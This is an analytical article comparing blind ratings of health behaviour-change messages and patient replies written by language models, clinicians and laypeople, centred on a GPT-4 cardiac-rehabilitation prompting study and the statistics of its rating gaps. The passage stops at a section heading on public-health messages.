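# Ratings of Health Messages Written by Language Models, Clinicians and Laypeople

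## What is compared and what the ratings measure

People who rate health messages without knowing who wrote them often score those written by large language models (LLMs) higher than those written by clinicians. LLMs are programs that are trained on large amounts of text and write in response to instructions. Researchers disagree about what the higher scores show.

In *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals*, Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues (2025) reviewed 15 studies that compared the empathy of chatbots and health professionals. At least one chatbot scored higher in 13 of the studies. The researchers interpret this as a challenge to the Topol Review, a 2019 report for the UK government that called empathy a human skill AI cannot replicate. They acknowledge that none of the raters was the patient who had asked the question.

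One of the two kinds of message in this research is the behaviour-change message, a short text meant to get someone to act for their health, such as by taking a walk, getting vaccinated or trying a treatment. Health services send these messages by text, by email or through a patient portal, and most recipients have not asked for them. *Designing Patient-Friendly Messages* (Griffin, Javier and colleagues, 2025) describes how a team at the US Veterans Health Administration wrote messages about treatments for chronic pain. Psychologists and pain specialists drafted the messages, the team revised them in line with a theory of motivation (preferring "might" and "could" to "should"), and three boards of patients and relatives then commented. Some patients suggested opening with "There's good news!", but others thought that would sound like an infomercial. Griffin and colleagues note that LLM messages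 are typically written without such a theory or patient feedback.

Some systems also choose when to send a message. A just-in-time adaptive intervention (JITAI) uses information it detects about a person's current situation, such as the weather or the hours spent sitting, to decide whether to send a prompt and which one.

The other kind of message is a reply to a patient's question. Of the 15 studies that Howcroft and colleagues reviewed, seven used emails or message logs from private medical records, six used questions from Reddit and other public forums, one used live chats and one used conversations at an outpatient reception desk. Unlike a prompt, which succeeds if the recipient takes the walk, a reply succeeds if the patient gets a correct answer and understands it.

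### How a rating study works

Researchers compare messages that people and models wrote for the same task. For behaviour-change messages, they usually invent the task. In *The Last JITAI?*, for instance, Haag, Kumar and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4, health professionals and laypeople the same descriptions of fictional cardiac rehabilitation patients. For replies, researchers mostly take questions that clinicians have already answered and put them to the model.

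In the second design, the clinicians were writing to a patient, in some cases as volunteers on a forum, and did not know that anyone would score their replies. Only two of the 15 studies had clinicians answering their own patients with access to their records. The human replies therefore show what some clinicians wrote in one setting, and a doctor's two-line forum reply may be a poor guide to what the same doctor would write to a patient they had treated for ten years. The model's replies were also produced under different conditions, since in two of the studies a human expert reviewed them and blocked unsafe ones.

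Next the researchers remove the names from the texts, mix them and give them to raters, whose scores are called blind ratings. Blinding keeps a rater's opinion of doctors or AI out of the score, but it doesn't hide style or length. Howcroft and colleagues cite two studies in which shorter replies from the model earned lower empathy scores, so raters are probably rewarding the model partly for writing more.

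The raters may be clinicians, laypeople, students or patients standing in for the one who asked. Each rater scores each text on Likert scales, which are numbered, for example, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (very much). The researchers then average the scores for each kind of writer and subtract one average from the other to get the rating gap.

How much to trust a gap in ratings depends partly on whether the analysis accounts for repeated ratings by the same person. Ten raters who score fifty texts each produce 500 ratings, but these are not independent, because a lenient rater tends to score all fifty texts higher. Haag and colleagues accounted for this with a statistical model that gives each rater a personal baseline. *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication* (2026), a review of ten studies, found that several treated repeated ratings as independent,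 which makes a sample look larger than it is.

### The dimensions

Raters seldom give a text a single overall mark. They score it on several dimensions, and the same six or so recur.

| Dimension | What the rater judges |
| --- | --- |
| Appropriateness | Whether it is right to send this message to this person in this situation |
| Engagement | Whether the text holds the reader's interest |
| Effectiveness | Whether the message will help the recipient reach a goal, such as more exercise |
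| Professionalism | Whether the content is professionally appropriate |
| Empathy | Whether the text conveys understanding of the reader and care for them |
| Clarity | Whether the reader can follow the text |

The first four follow the questions Haag and colleagues asked their raters. In a JITAI study, appropriateness covers the decision to send as well as the wording, so a well-worded message can score badly because it arrives at 10:30 p.m.

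Effectiveness is the easiest rating to misread. Raters who score it are predicting how a message will affect other people's behaviour, and this prediction is usually called perceived effectiveness. Actual effectiveness is the change in behaviour, intention or health that a message causes, and nobody can determine it by reading the message.

Some researchers assess clarity by asking for a quality score, some use a readability formula, and a few give readers comprehension questions, the only one of these methods that measures whether readers understood the text.

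Empathy is the most contested of the rated qualities. In health care the word usually means the ability to understand a patient's emotions, which is a property of a person. A rater reading an anonymous text can judge only how the text comes across. Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025) put the word in quotation marks in the title of their experiment, *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?* The wording of the question also varies. Among the studies that Howcroft and colleagues collected, one team had raters score "empathy or bedside manner", another asked how "empathetic or friendly" a reply was, and a third asked about compassion. A fourth team used no scale and instead counted phrases of appreciation, acknowledgement and compassion in chat transcripts. By that count the dermatologists showed more empathy overall, though the model used more phrases of compassion.

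### Single questions and validated questionnaires

Most of these scores come from single-item scales, on which raters answer one question per dimension with a number. These scales are quick to use, but if two raters understand "empathetic" differently, their numbers do not measure the same thing, and a single question is not enough to reveal the difference.

A validated questionnaire approaches the same quality through several questions, and its developers have tested it beforehand. They check whether the answers hang together and whether the total agrees with other measures of the same quality. The standard example for empathy is the Consultation and Relational Empathy (CARE) measure, which dates from 2004. A patient scores a clinician from 1 (poor) to 5 (excellent) on ten points, for a total between 10 and 50. As listed in *Determinants of patient enablement at primary health care centres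 in central Ethiopia*, the ten are:

- making the patient feel at ease
- letting the patient tell their story
- listening
- taking an interest in the patient as a person
- fully understanding the patient's concerns
- showing care and compassion
- being positive
- explaining things clearly
- helping the patient take control
- involving the patient in decisions about treatment

*Assessment of empathy by simulated patients* reports that the measure's developers regard its first six items as mainly about feeling and its last four as mainly about thinking and behaviour. The paper also reports that the measure has a Cronbach's alpha, a statistic for how consistently people answer a set of items, of 0.93 out of a maximum of 1.

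Of the 15 studies in the review by Howcroft and colleagues, 14 used unvalidated measures and one used CARE. The other 14 should not necessarily have used CARE, because it was built for a different situation. In *Measuring empathic, person-centred communication in primary care nurses* (Bikker, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2015), patients filled it in immediately after seeing the nurse. A stranger reading one anonymous paragraph has little basis for scoring how well its writer listened. Haag and colleagues gave a similar reason for writing their own questions: the validated questionnaires were complex, and nobody had validated them for judging messages that no patient had yet received. Their reason is fair, but it leaves the field with scores whose meaning depends on one adjective.

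### Two senses of professionalism

Ratings of professionalism depend even more on how raters understand the adjective, because the word has two established meanings. In everyday English it covers skill, good judgement and polite behaviour in someone trained for a job. Raters who mark a text as professional are applying something close to this meaning, but they can judge only the text's tone, its correctness as far as they can tell, and whether it suits the occasion.

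In medical ethics, "professionalism" has a broader meaning. The reference document is *The Physician Charter* (2002), which the American Board of Internal Medicine (ABIM) Foundation wrote with two partner bodies. It rests on three principles (the primacy of patient welfare, patient autonomy and social justice) and sets out ten commitments. Physicians agree to maintain their competence for life, tell patients promptly when a medical error has injured them, disclose conflicts of interest, help discipline colleagues who fall short, and accept scrutiny from outside the profession.

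Mueller (2015), in *Teaching and Assessing Professionalism in Medical Learners and Practicing Physicians*, explains that physicians owe patients a fiduciary duty, an obligation to act in the patient's interest, because sick people are vulnerable and physicians have knowledge and powers that patients lack. In return, society allows the profession to train, license and expel its own members. British doctors are also "personally accountable" for their practice and must be ready to justify their decisions, under General Medical Council (GMC) standards that the University of Manchester's *Duties of a Doctor* reproduces for medical students.

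The two senses overlap. Mueller counts communication among the foundations of professionalism, next to clinical competence and ethics, and reports that about 200 Mayo Clinic patients were asked to describe their best and worst experiences with doctors. The ideal doctor that emerged from their answers was, among other things, empathetic, forthright and respectful. Some of these qualities show in a written message. But Mueller also holds that no single tool can assess a physician's professionalism. Assessors need feedback from colleagues and patients, reports of critical incidents and other evidence, gathered over a whole career. A score from 1 to 7 on a short message covers a small part of this, and most of the rest has no counterpart for an LLM, which has no career or licence.

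### From a rating gap to a probability

Rating gaps from different studies come on different scales. Some researchers use 1 to 5, some 1 to 7, some 1 to 10, and one team in the Howcroft review used a six-point scale on which 1 was the best mark. To compare them, statisticians divide the gap by the spread of the scores. The result is the standardised mean difference (SMD), also known as Cohen's *d*:

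SMD = (average of group A − average of group B) / standard deviation of the scores

In an invented study, messages from a model average 5.5 on a seven-point scale and messages from clinicians average 4.75, with a standard deviation of 1.5 in both groups. The gap is 0.75 points, so the standardized mean difference (SMD) is 0.75 / 1.5 = 0.5. In a second invented study, on a ten-point scale, the averages are 7 and 6 and the standard deviation is 2. The gap is larger, at 1 point, but the SMD is again 1 / 2 = 0.5.

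An SMD also converts into the chance that a randomly chosen score from group A is higher than a randomly chosen score from group B. If scores in both groups follow a bell curve with the same spread, the difference between two random scores also follows a bell curve, with a standard deviation √2 times as large. In the first invented study, that difference averages 0.75 and has a standard deviation of about 2.12, so the chance that it is above zero is the share of a standard bell curve below 0.75 / 2.12 = 0.35, which is 64%. In general, the probability is Φ(SMD / √2), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x. An SMD of 0 gives 50%, and an SMD of 0.8 gives 71%.

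Howcroft and colleagues pooled 13 studies and found a standardised mean difference (SMD) of 0.87 in favour of the chatbots, which they convert to a 73% chance that the chatbot seems more empathic than the clinician. In the one study that used the CARE questionnaire, patients with multiple sclerosis compared ChatGPT's answers with neurologists'. The gap was 1.38 points on a 10-to-50 scale, which is an SMD of 0.15, or a 54% chance that ChatGPT seems more empathic. That study also differed from the others in ways besides the questionnaire, so the small gap cannot be attributed to CARE alone.

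Lakens (2013), in *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science*, warns against relying on the customary labels for standardized mean differences (SMDs) of small (0.2), medium (0.5) and large (0.8), which are arbitrary. An intervention that reliably reduced suicides with an SMD of 0.1 would matter a great deal, whereas an SMD of 1 in ratings of friendliness may matter very little.

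Lakens also describes a problem that can affect rating studies, where the same person often scores both kinds of text. Some researchers divide the mean difference by the standard deviation of the differences between paired scores. When the paired scores are strongly correlated, that standard deviation is smaller, so the SMD is larger. With a correlation of 0.8, the SMD of 0.5 in the invented example becomes 0.79, even though the ratings are the same.

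The probability is also approximate, because Likert scores are whole numbers with a ceiling and follow a bell curve only roughly. The spread in the formula usually mixes differences between texts with differences between raters, so the 73% compares one person's score for one text with another score, which is not quite the chance that one text is better than another.

### Truth, safety, effect and responsibility

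However large the gap, four questions about a message remain open after the raters have finished.

Clinicians who rate messages may catch factual errors that patients often cannot. In one German study covered by *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, physicians marked a few of ChatGPT's answers as potentially harmful, but patients still rated those answers highly.

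A safety rating covers whether a message is safe for the person receiving it, and even accurate advice can be wrong for a particular reader. For example, advice to take a brisk walk suits most people some weeks after a heart attack, but not someone who has a fever that day. Raters can judge this only to the extent that the researchers have described the recipient to them.

Haag and colleagues caution that their ratings do not prove that a message works. Testing this requires a trial in which comparable groups of people receive different messages and researchers measure what each group does next.

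Under the GMC's *Artificial intelligence and innovative technologies*, doctors are responsible for the decisions they take when using AI, and those who create, test and update a tool are responsible for that work. The Medical Council of New Zealand's *Guidance on using artificial intelligence in patient care* also holds doctors responsible for the care they provide. These rules suit a doctor who reads a draft before sending it better than a phone app that writes and delivers a message without a clinician checking it. Mourão and Juliasse (2026), in *Accountability for large language models in health care*, call the resulting gap an "accountability vacuum". They want health services to name the responsible parties before a model goes into use. They also warn against treating text as authoritative because it is fluent, and fluency is a good part of what blind raters score.

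## The study that rated professionalism directly

Haag and colleagues set out to test the case in which an app writes and sends its own prompts without a clinician reading them first. Most of them work at the Ludwig Boltzmann Institute for Digital Health and Prevention in Salzburg, and they are interested in people recovering from heart disease. These patients exercise with professional support during cardiac rehabilitation, but appointments then become less frequent and many patients become inactive again. A well-timed phone prompt might replace some of that support.

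Developers have had two ways to build such a system. They can write rules in advance, such as suggesting a walk if the user has sat for two hours and it isn't raining, but the number of rules multiplies with every variable. Or they can let an algorithm learn from each user's reactions, but this takes a lot of data, and an annoyed user may delete the app before the algorithm has learned anything. Either way, most apps pick their text from a fixed list. Haag and colleagues asked whether GPT-4 could both decide when to prompt and write the prompt, and had raters score the results for professionalism and three other qualities.

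Haag and colleagues' 2024 preprint had a subtitle about the "Unreasonable Effectiveness" of language models. They replaced that phrase with "Exploring" in the version published in April 2025 at CHI, a conference on human-computer interaction. The new wording suits the study better because no patient in it received a prompt.

### Fifteen situations and 450 responses

The three invented patients are Oliver, Markus and Emily Thompson. Their cardiac risk ranges from rather low to rather high, and each has the kind of personal details, health measurements and habits a clinic might have on file. Haag and colleagues put each patient in five situations, some better moments for a prompt than others. In one, Emily is knitting on a Thursday evening after a couple of hours of television, and in another she is about to fall asleep at 10:33 p.m. In other situations, Oliver has a cold, and Markus has a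 day off and a walk planned. A cardiologist and a sports scientist checked that the patients and situations were realistic.

Ten clinicians, ten laypeople and ten separate GPT-4 chats each responded to all 15 situations, giving 450 responses. The study used ten chats because GPT-4 answers the same prompt differently each time. All thirty had the same instructions. For each situation, they first decided whether the app should send anything. If so, they wrote a notification of at most 75 characters and a longer text of 100 to 300 characters for the user to read in the app. If not, they explained why.

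Six of the ten clinicians were clinical exercise physiologists, and the others were a nurse, a cardiologist, a physical therapist and a sports scientist. All worked in the UK, saw patients regularly and had experience recommending exercise. They received a £30 voucher. The laypeople came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and had never given such advice. They received £10, plus £5 if their work was satisfactory.

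The 300-character limit kept GPT-4 from gaining an advantage by writing very long messages. It could still have written longer messages than the physiologists within that limit, so length may account for a little of the gap in ratings.

A separate group of 38 people rated the responses. Two of the 27 lay raters regularly gave friends advice on exercise. Ten of the 11 clinician raters worked in cardiac rehabilitation as physiologists, physiotherapists, nurses or a team lead, and the eleventh was a researcher who supported patients there. Each rater scored 50 responses, and every response got three lay ratings and at least one from a clinician.

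Raters saw the same patient and situation data as the writers, plus a short prose description of the scene. The writers did not see this description and had to work out the scene from a list of variables. Language models easily turn lists into sentences, and a person on their eleventh situation could overlook a line, so the task may have suited GPT-4 for reasons that have little to do with health care.

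### The questions and the scores

Haag and colleagues began every question with "What do you think" and used a seven-point scale. For appropriateness, they asked "how appropriate is it to send this JITAI" to this patient in these circumstances. For engagement, they asked "how engaging are the messages?", and for effectiveness, they asked "how effective will this JITAI be" in helping the user reach their activity goals. For professionalism, they asked "how professionally appropriate is the content of this JITAI?"

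Haag and colleagues seem to have hoped that this last question would identify dangerous messages, although it doesn't mention safety. To find out what clinicians thought of GPT-4's professionalism, they searched the comments for mentions of risk, and they cite the high professionalism scores that clinicians gave when discussing patient safety.

The table gives the average scores from the 2024 preprint, with standard deviations in brackets. The last column is the SMD between GPT-4 and the clinicians, calculated from those figures.

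| Scale | Raters | GPT-4 | Clinicians | Laypeople | SMD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Appropriateness | Lay | 5.47 (1.26) | 4.60 (1.67) | 4.47 (1.53) | 0.59 |
| | Clinician | 5.44 (2.09) | 4.57 (2.41) | 4.69 (2.42) | 0.39 |
| Engagement | Lay | 5.94 (0.90) | 4.58 (1.66) | 4.35 (1.54) | 1.02 |
| | Clinician | 6.07 (1.46) | 4.75 (2.35) | 4.83 (2.21) | 0.67 |
| Effectiveness | Lay | 5.85 (0.96) | 4.58 (1.58) | 4.36 (1.51) | 0.97 |
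| | Clinician | 6.07 (1.56) | 4.83 (2.27) | 4.96 (2.14) | 0.64 |
| Professionalism | Lay | 5.86 (0.91) | 4.74 (1.55) | 4.54 (1.37) | 0.88 |
| | Clinician | 5.97 (1.72) | 4.85 (2.24) | 5.02 (2.17) | 0.56 |

GPT-4 comes first in every row. Its lead over the clinicians is smallest on appropriateness (0.87 points with both groups of raters) and largest on engagement (1.36 and 1.32). Appropriateness is the only scale on which raters directly judged the decision to send a message, so the model seems to have been further ahead in wording than in timing. GPT-4 also led for all three patients, including the one at highest risk.

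The lead over the clinicians' messages on professionalism is 1.12 points with both groups of raters. The interval is 0.82 to 1.41 for the lay ratings and 0.67 to 1.56 for the clinicians' ratings.

### The same gap as two effect sizes

For the lay raters, the pooled standard deviation is √((0.91² + 1.55²) / 2) = 1.27, which gives an SMD of 0.88. For the clinician raters, it is √((1.72² + 2.24²) / 2) = 2.00, which gives an SMD of 0.56. These SMDs imply that a GPT-4 response would score higher than a clinician's response 73% of the time with lay raters and 65% of the time with clinician raters.

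The lay spread is smaller partly because the lay figures appear to describe averages of the three ratings each response received, and averaging cancels some of the disagreement between raters. Haag and colleagues measured a Cohen's kappa of 0.53 among the lay raters, where 0 means they agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 means they always agree. If two raters' scores for the same response also correlate at about 0.5, averaging three ratings multiplies the spread by √((1 + 2 × 0.5) / 3) = 0.82. The spread of single lay ratings would then be roughly 1.56, and the SMD roughly 0.72. The rest of the difference comes from the clinician raters, who used more of the scale.

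The 0.56 figure describes one clinician's view of one response, and 0.88 describes the judgment of a small lay panel. Anyone who pools this study with others has to choose between them, and the choice changes the apparent effect by half even though the ratings stay the same.

GPT-4's responses were also more even in quality than the clinicians', with a standard deviation of 0.91 against 1.55 in the lay raters' scores. Raters agreed more about GPT-4's responses (kappa of 0.64) than about the clinicians' (0.50) or the laypeople's (0.42). Some of the average gap may come from the weakest human responses, because any ten people will include a few who write badly or hurry. The best of the ten clinicians could have matched GPT-4 without the averages showing it.

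### Expected feelings and written comments

Raters also guessed how the patient would feel after getting the message or getting no message. Haag and colleagues asked about seven emotions and included annoyance and frustration because users who feel these tend to give up on health apps.

Lay raters expected GPT-4's responses to make the patient happier (4.23 out of 7, against 3.51 for the clinicians' and 3.38 for the laypeople's) and less annoyed (2.09, against 2.77 and 2.56). Clinician raters gave almost the same numbers. GPT-4 did significantly better on all seven emotions with both groups of raters, except that clinician raters did not expect its responses to scare patients significantly less than laypeople's responses would. The gaps on the negative emotions are modest because no group's messages struck raters as very upsetting. The patients were fictional, so the ratings are only predictions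 of how patients would feel.

The raters' optional comments showed a similar pattern to their scores. The paper's first author sorted the 228 comments that lay raters left on GPT-4's responses and counted 75% as positive and 14% as negative. Lay raters' comments on the clinicians' responses were 47% positive and 39% negative, and their comments on the laypeople's responses were 36% positive and 49% negative. Clinician raters were more critical of the clinicians' responses than lay raters were, with 37% of their comments positive and 47% negative.

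Raters praised GPT-4's messages for fitting the person and the situation. For example, one clinician liked that a message to Emily suggested indoor exercise because the weather was poor. A lay rater wrote of a clinician's message to Markus, who already had a walk planned, "I would think it was automated and not relevant". Another lay rater worried that a clinician's warning about the risk of a second heart attack would make an anxious patient worse.

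Lay raters complained 24 times about the timing of GPT-4's prompts, 24 times about the clinicians' and 37 times about the laypeople's. But they said the patient would feel bad as a result in only six of the complaints about GPT-4, compared with ten about the clinicians and 18 about the laypeople. One rater expected to be groggy and a bit frustrated when an early-morning GPT-4 prompt arrived, but thought it would motivate them anyway. Friendly wording seems to have made raters more forgiving of bad timing. If so, the appropriateness scores, which are meant to measure whether sending the message was the right decision, also partly reflect its style.

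Haag and colleagues report signs of potentially harmful advice in 3% of the clinician raters' 78 comments on GPT-4's responses and 11% of their 74 comments on the clinicians' responses, or about two comments and about eight. One of the two comments on GPT-4's responses was about a suggestion that Oliver take a light walk with a cold; the rater would rather have let him rest.

These figures are not error rates per message, because comments were optional. The clinician raters wrote 207 comments for 550 ratings, and a rater could notice a hazard and give a low score without mentioning it. Measuring the error rate per message would require checking all 150 responses from each group against a clinical standard.

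### Clinicians scored no better than laypeople

The lay raters scored the clinicians' responses 0.13 to 0.23 points higher than the laypeople's on all four scales, but none of these differences was significant. The clinician raters, who work in cardiac rehabilitation, scored the laypeople's responses slightly higher on all four scales, including professionalism, where the laypeople's responses received 5.02 and the clinicians' 4.85.

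Researchers usually check that a new questionnaire separates groups that ought to differ. For example, a test of French should give French teachers higher marks than beginners. In this study, the scale for professional appropriateness failed to separate people who recommend exercise for a living from people who have never done so, and there are several possible reasons.

Expertise may add little to this task. Writing a 75-character notification that suggests a short walk doesn't require training in exercise physiology, and clinicians don't normally write notifications. This explanation is plausible for the wording but less plausible for the decision to send, because clinicians are trained to know when a heart patient should rest, and the clinician raters scored laypeople no lower than clinicians there either (4.69 against 4.57).

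Or the responses may show expertise that the scale doesn't measure. A clinician might hold back a prompt for a sound medical reason, and a rater might see only that an inactive patient got no encouragement. A clinician might also mention the danger of another heart attack because it is true and relevant, and lose points for being discouraging.

The third possibility is that clinicians do write better prompts and that ten writers per group were too few to show it.

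Whichever explanation is right, the clinicians' average of 4.74 does not represent a professional standard that GPT-4 exceeded. Haag and colleagues call the clinicians' work the "gold standard", but on the study's own scales the clinicians scored level with ten people recruited on Prolific. GPT-4 outscored people who were writing short motivational texts without practice.

### Ten writers per group

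Haag and colleagues' statistical model allows for some raters being more generous than others, but not for some writers being better than others. It treats the 150 clinician responses as if each came from a different clinician, when ten clinicians wrote 15 each. If one of them had a stiff style, it will have affected all 15 of their responses.

Statisticians correct for this with a design effect, the factor by which such clustering inflates the variance of an average:

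design effect = 1 + (responses per writer − 1) × ρ

Here ρ is the correlation between the scores of two responses by the same writer. Suppose ρ is 0.3, so that writers differ noticeably but the situation matters more. The design effect is then 1 + 14 × 0.3 = 5.2, and the 150 responses carry about as much information as 29 independent ones.

The consequence for the lay ratings of professionalism is simple to work out:

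1. Without clustering, the standard error of the gap is √(0.91² / 150 + 1.55² / 150) = 0.147. The interval is 1.12 ± 1.96 × 0.147, or 0.83 to 1.41, which is almost exactly the published one.
2. With clustering, the standard error grows by √5.2 = 2.28, to 0.335.
3. The interval becomes 1.12 ± 0.66, or about 0.5 to 1.8.

The interval for the gap stays above zero even at a correlation of 0.8, where the ratings would depend almost entirely on who was writing. The calculation is also slightly unfair to GPT-4, because it treats the ten chats as ten different writers when they are ten samples from one model. If only the clinicians' responses are clustered, the interval is about 0.5 to 1.7. For the clinician raters, whose single ratings are noisier, the same spread between writers gives roughly 0.4 to 1.8.

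The value of 0.3 is an assumption, but readers can replace it with one calculated from the anonymised ratings, which Haag and colleagues have posted with their analysis scripts.

The correction does change how to read the comparison between clinicians and laypeople. Lay raters scored clinicians 0.20 points higher than laypeople on professionalism. With the same correlation, the interval runs from about half a point in the laypeople's favour to nearly a full point in the clinicians' favour. The data are therefore compatible with clinicians having an advantage over laypeople almost as large as GPT-4's lead over clinicians. The study can support the claim that GPT-4 outscored these clinicians by a clear margin, but not the claim that clinicians do no better than laypeople.

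All thirty sets of responses covered the same 15 situations, so the comparison between writers is fair, but a different 15 might produce a larger or smaller gap.

### Guessing the writer, then knowing

Towards the end of the session, Haag and colleagues told the raters that the responses came from three kinds of writer and asked them to guess which was which. The lay raters got 54 of 162 guesses right, exactly the one-third expected by chance. The clinician raters got 19 of 54. Both groups had predicted they would do about 1.7 times better than they did.

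Lay raters guessed "GPT-4" about half the time, whoever had written the response. They gave that answer for 43% of GPT-4's responses, 46% of the clinicians' and 57% of the laypeople's. According to the preprint, the 43% shows that they recognised GPT-4's responses at a rate above chance, but they attributed the other responses to GPT-4 more often. Clinician raters did much the same and attributed 61% of the laypeople's responses to GPT-4.

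Both lay and clinician raters most often guessed that a clinician had written GPT-4's messages. They seem to have assumed that professionals wrote the good messages and a machine wrote the weak ones. This makes the blind scores more credible, since raters who can't recognise the model's writing can't favour it or mark it down for being AI.

For a last batch of responses, the raters knew who had written each one. Haag and colleagues compared the appropriateness scores for this batch with those the same raters had given blind. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if knowing the writer had no effect on the scores.

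| Raters | Writer | Writer hidden | Writer known | p |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lay | GPT-4 | 4.85 | 5.09 | 0.47 |
| Lay | Clinicians | 4.75 | 5.45 | 0.10 |
| Lay | Laypeople | 4.20 | 3.44 | 0.06 |
| Clinician | GPT-4 | 5.61 | 4.44 | 0.10 |
| Clinician | Clinicians | 4.44 | 5.28 | 0.17 |
| Clinician | Laypeople | 3.06 | 3.94 | 0.25 |

Haag and colleagues conclude that the lay raters had no general bias against AI and that the clinicians may have had a slight one. They add that people who sign up to Prolific may be more open to new technology than the general public.

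No change in the table is statistically significant, so "no bias" and "a substantial bias" are both still possible. Still, clinicians' responses had the highest average scores from both groups of raters once raters knew who wrote them. Among clinician raters, GPT-4's average went from 1.17 points above that of the clinicians' responses to 0.84 below it.

Part of that may be chance, because the hidden and known scores belong to different responses and each rater saw only a few of them. When lay raters didn't know who wrote the responses, GPT-4's lead was only 0.10 in this subsample, compared with 0.87 in the whole study, which shows how much differences of this size can vary. Larger experiments that reveal the writer are a better guide. The comparison also covers only appropriateness. Professionalism is the quality one would most expect to depend on who is speaking, but the study can't show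 whether GPT-4 keeps its 1.12-point lead on that scale when raters know a machine wrote the response.

### Limits that the researchers name

Haag and colleagues acknowledge most of what their design leaves out. Writing prompts for a phone app is not part of clinicians' normal work, and the researchers say their results don't show whether a language model could take over tasks clinicians now do. No health service could pay clinicians to write a new prompt for every patient several times a day, and the researchers suggest that clinicians might check or oversee such messages instead.

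The patients were fictional and the researchers wrote the situations, so nobody read the prompts in daily life. The researchers want trials in everyday care that use validated questionnaires. They used one model, GPT-4, and one set of instructions. They compared it with other models only informally, in August 2023, when it seemed better than Google's Bard and Microsoft's Bing.

The missing comparison with existing apps matters more to anyone deciding what to install. The alternative to GPT-4 in a rehabilitation app is a set of rules that chooses from a list of stock messages, and the study didn't test one. Haag and colleagues argue that a comparison is "almost impossible" because language models can use patchy and varied information that rules can't. That seems too pessimistic. A rule-based app could receive the same 15 situations, use whichever variables its rules cover, and have its output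 scored by the same raters. It might do badly, but it would be useful to know how badly. *Structured Exploration vs. Generative Flexibility* (2026) makes a related comparison in the field, between language models and bandits, which are algorithms that learn by trial which of several options to choose.

### A newer model and people's own situations

Haag and colleagues limited their results to GPT-4 as it was during one week of June 2023, because OpenAI kept changing the model. That version is now out of date, but this matters less than it would for a test of medical knowledge, since a newer model is unlikely to be worse at writing a friendly 300-character message. Measuring the current size of the gap would require new ratings.

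Part of the same group has since tested a newer model. For *Personality as Relational Infrastructure*, Hofer, Haag and colleagues (2026) recruited 90 adults through Prolific who described themselves as sedentary and said they intended to be more active in their free time. Each described five moments from the past week in detail, including their mood, stress, the weather and what they were doing. Eight versions of a system built on ChatGPT-4o then decided whether to send a prompt for each moment and, if so, wrote one. Some versions received only brief instructions, while others had extra training on feedback from earlier participants. Half of the eight also used the person's results on a personality test.

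In this study, raters answered the question "How professional is this message?", which left out the word "appropriate". The 2,343 answers averaged 5.19 out of 7, compared with 5.26 for appropriateness of sending, 4.90 for engagement and 4.72 for effectiveness.

All four averages are lower than those lay raters gave GPT-4 in the earlier study, and the drop is largest for effectiveness, from 5.85 to 4.72. One possible reason is that people find a prompt to go for a walk more convincing when it is meant for someone else. But the two studies also differ in model, instructions, message length and raters, so comparing them can't show whether this is the cause. This study included no messages written by people, so it can't compare the ratings of human and model messages, and it did not measure whether anyone moved more.

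Hofer and colleagues estimate that 59% of the variation in professionalism scores came from differences between raters, more than from everything about the messages combined. This is the study's most useful finding for interpreting the earlier study, and it supports the decision by Haag and colleagues to give each rater a personal baseline. It is also a reason for caution about any study that compares one group of raters' scores for a model with another group's scores for clinicians.

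The systems' ratings differed little. The versions with extra training or examples did not score consistently better than the one with brief instructions, and adding personality information made no detectable difference to how professional an individual message seemed. People who happened to receive a larger share of personality-based messages rated the messages as more professional overall. But those shares ranged only from 40% to 57% and depended on when the model initiated messages, so Hofer and colleagues treat the result as preliminary. As with the clinicians and laypeople, it is hard to tell whether the messages were equally good or whether a single seven-point question is too coarse to separate them.

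## Blind ratings of coaching and public-health messages

GPT-4 outscored clinicians on every scale that Haag and colleagues used. In other comparisons of behaviour-change messages, raters sometimes preferred the model's messages and sometimes a person's, and in several the rating gap was close to zero or changed with the topic. The studies differed in their prompts, their human writers and which texts raters saw, and these differences seem to explain much of the disagreement.

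### One coach and two prompts

In *Comparing Large Language Model AI and Human-Generated Coaching Messages*, Huang, Berry and colleagues (2025) drew their 87 raters from a year-long weight-loss trial in the US, so the raters were the kind of people who receive such messages. The researchers took five weekly records from earlier participants, of which two showed weight loss, two weight gain and one no change. For each record, an experienced coach with a master's degree wrote a message of up to five sentences, and GPT-3.5 wrote another from similar instructions. Raters imagined that the data were their own and scored each message's helpfulness from 1 to 5, without knowing that a model had written half of them.

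The first 47 raters preferred the coach. They gave 89% of the coach's messages a score of 3 or more, compared with 66% of GPT-3.5's. Raters found the model's messages formulaic and sometimes bossy. One called the tone almost "patronizing", while another liked that the coach sounded curious about what might have gone wrong that week.

Huang and colleagues then changed the prompt to ask GPT-3.5 for "a very encouraging and empathetic message with touches of humor" that addressed the reader directly in a single paragraph. A new group of 40 raters gave 3 or more to 82% of the new messages and to 88% of the coach's messages, which had not been changed. The new group recognised 50% of GPT-3.5's messages as AI, compared with 70% for the first group.

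Adding a few words to the prompt closed most of the gap between coaches and models. The first round alone would have looked like good evidence that coaches write better than models. Most comparisons in this field use only one prompt, so they can't show how much of their result comes from that prompt.

The article calls the revised messages "just as helpful" as the coach's, which overstates the result a little, because raters still scored the coach higher (p = 0.037). However, that test treats 200 pairs of ratings from 40 people as independent. If the five differences from each rater correlate at only 0.1, the p-value rises to about 0.08, so the coach may have kept a small lead or none. The article's SMDs, 0.55 before the change and 0.15 after it, appear to use the spread of paired differences, a method Lakens warns about, so they are not comparable with the 0.56 from the clinician raters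 in Haag and colleagues' study.

The study also had only one coach, who wrote five messages, so it can't show how coaches in general would do. GPT-3.5 sometimes misread the prompt, and in those cases the researchers picked a message from several outputs.

Huang and colleagues provide a rough comparison with a rule-based app, which Haag and colleagues left out. In earlier research on the same trial, participants gave 3 or more to 60% of the messages from its rule-based system. Different people rated different messages, so the figures are only loosely comparable. Still, the revised GPT-3.5 messages seem to have scored higher than the rule-based messages by a wider margin than they trailed the coach's.

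### Tweets, official posts and expert slogans

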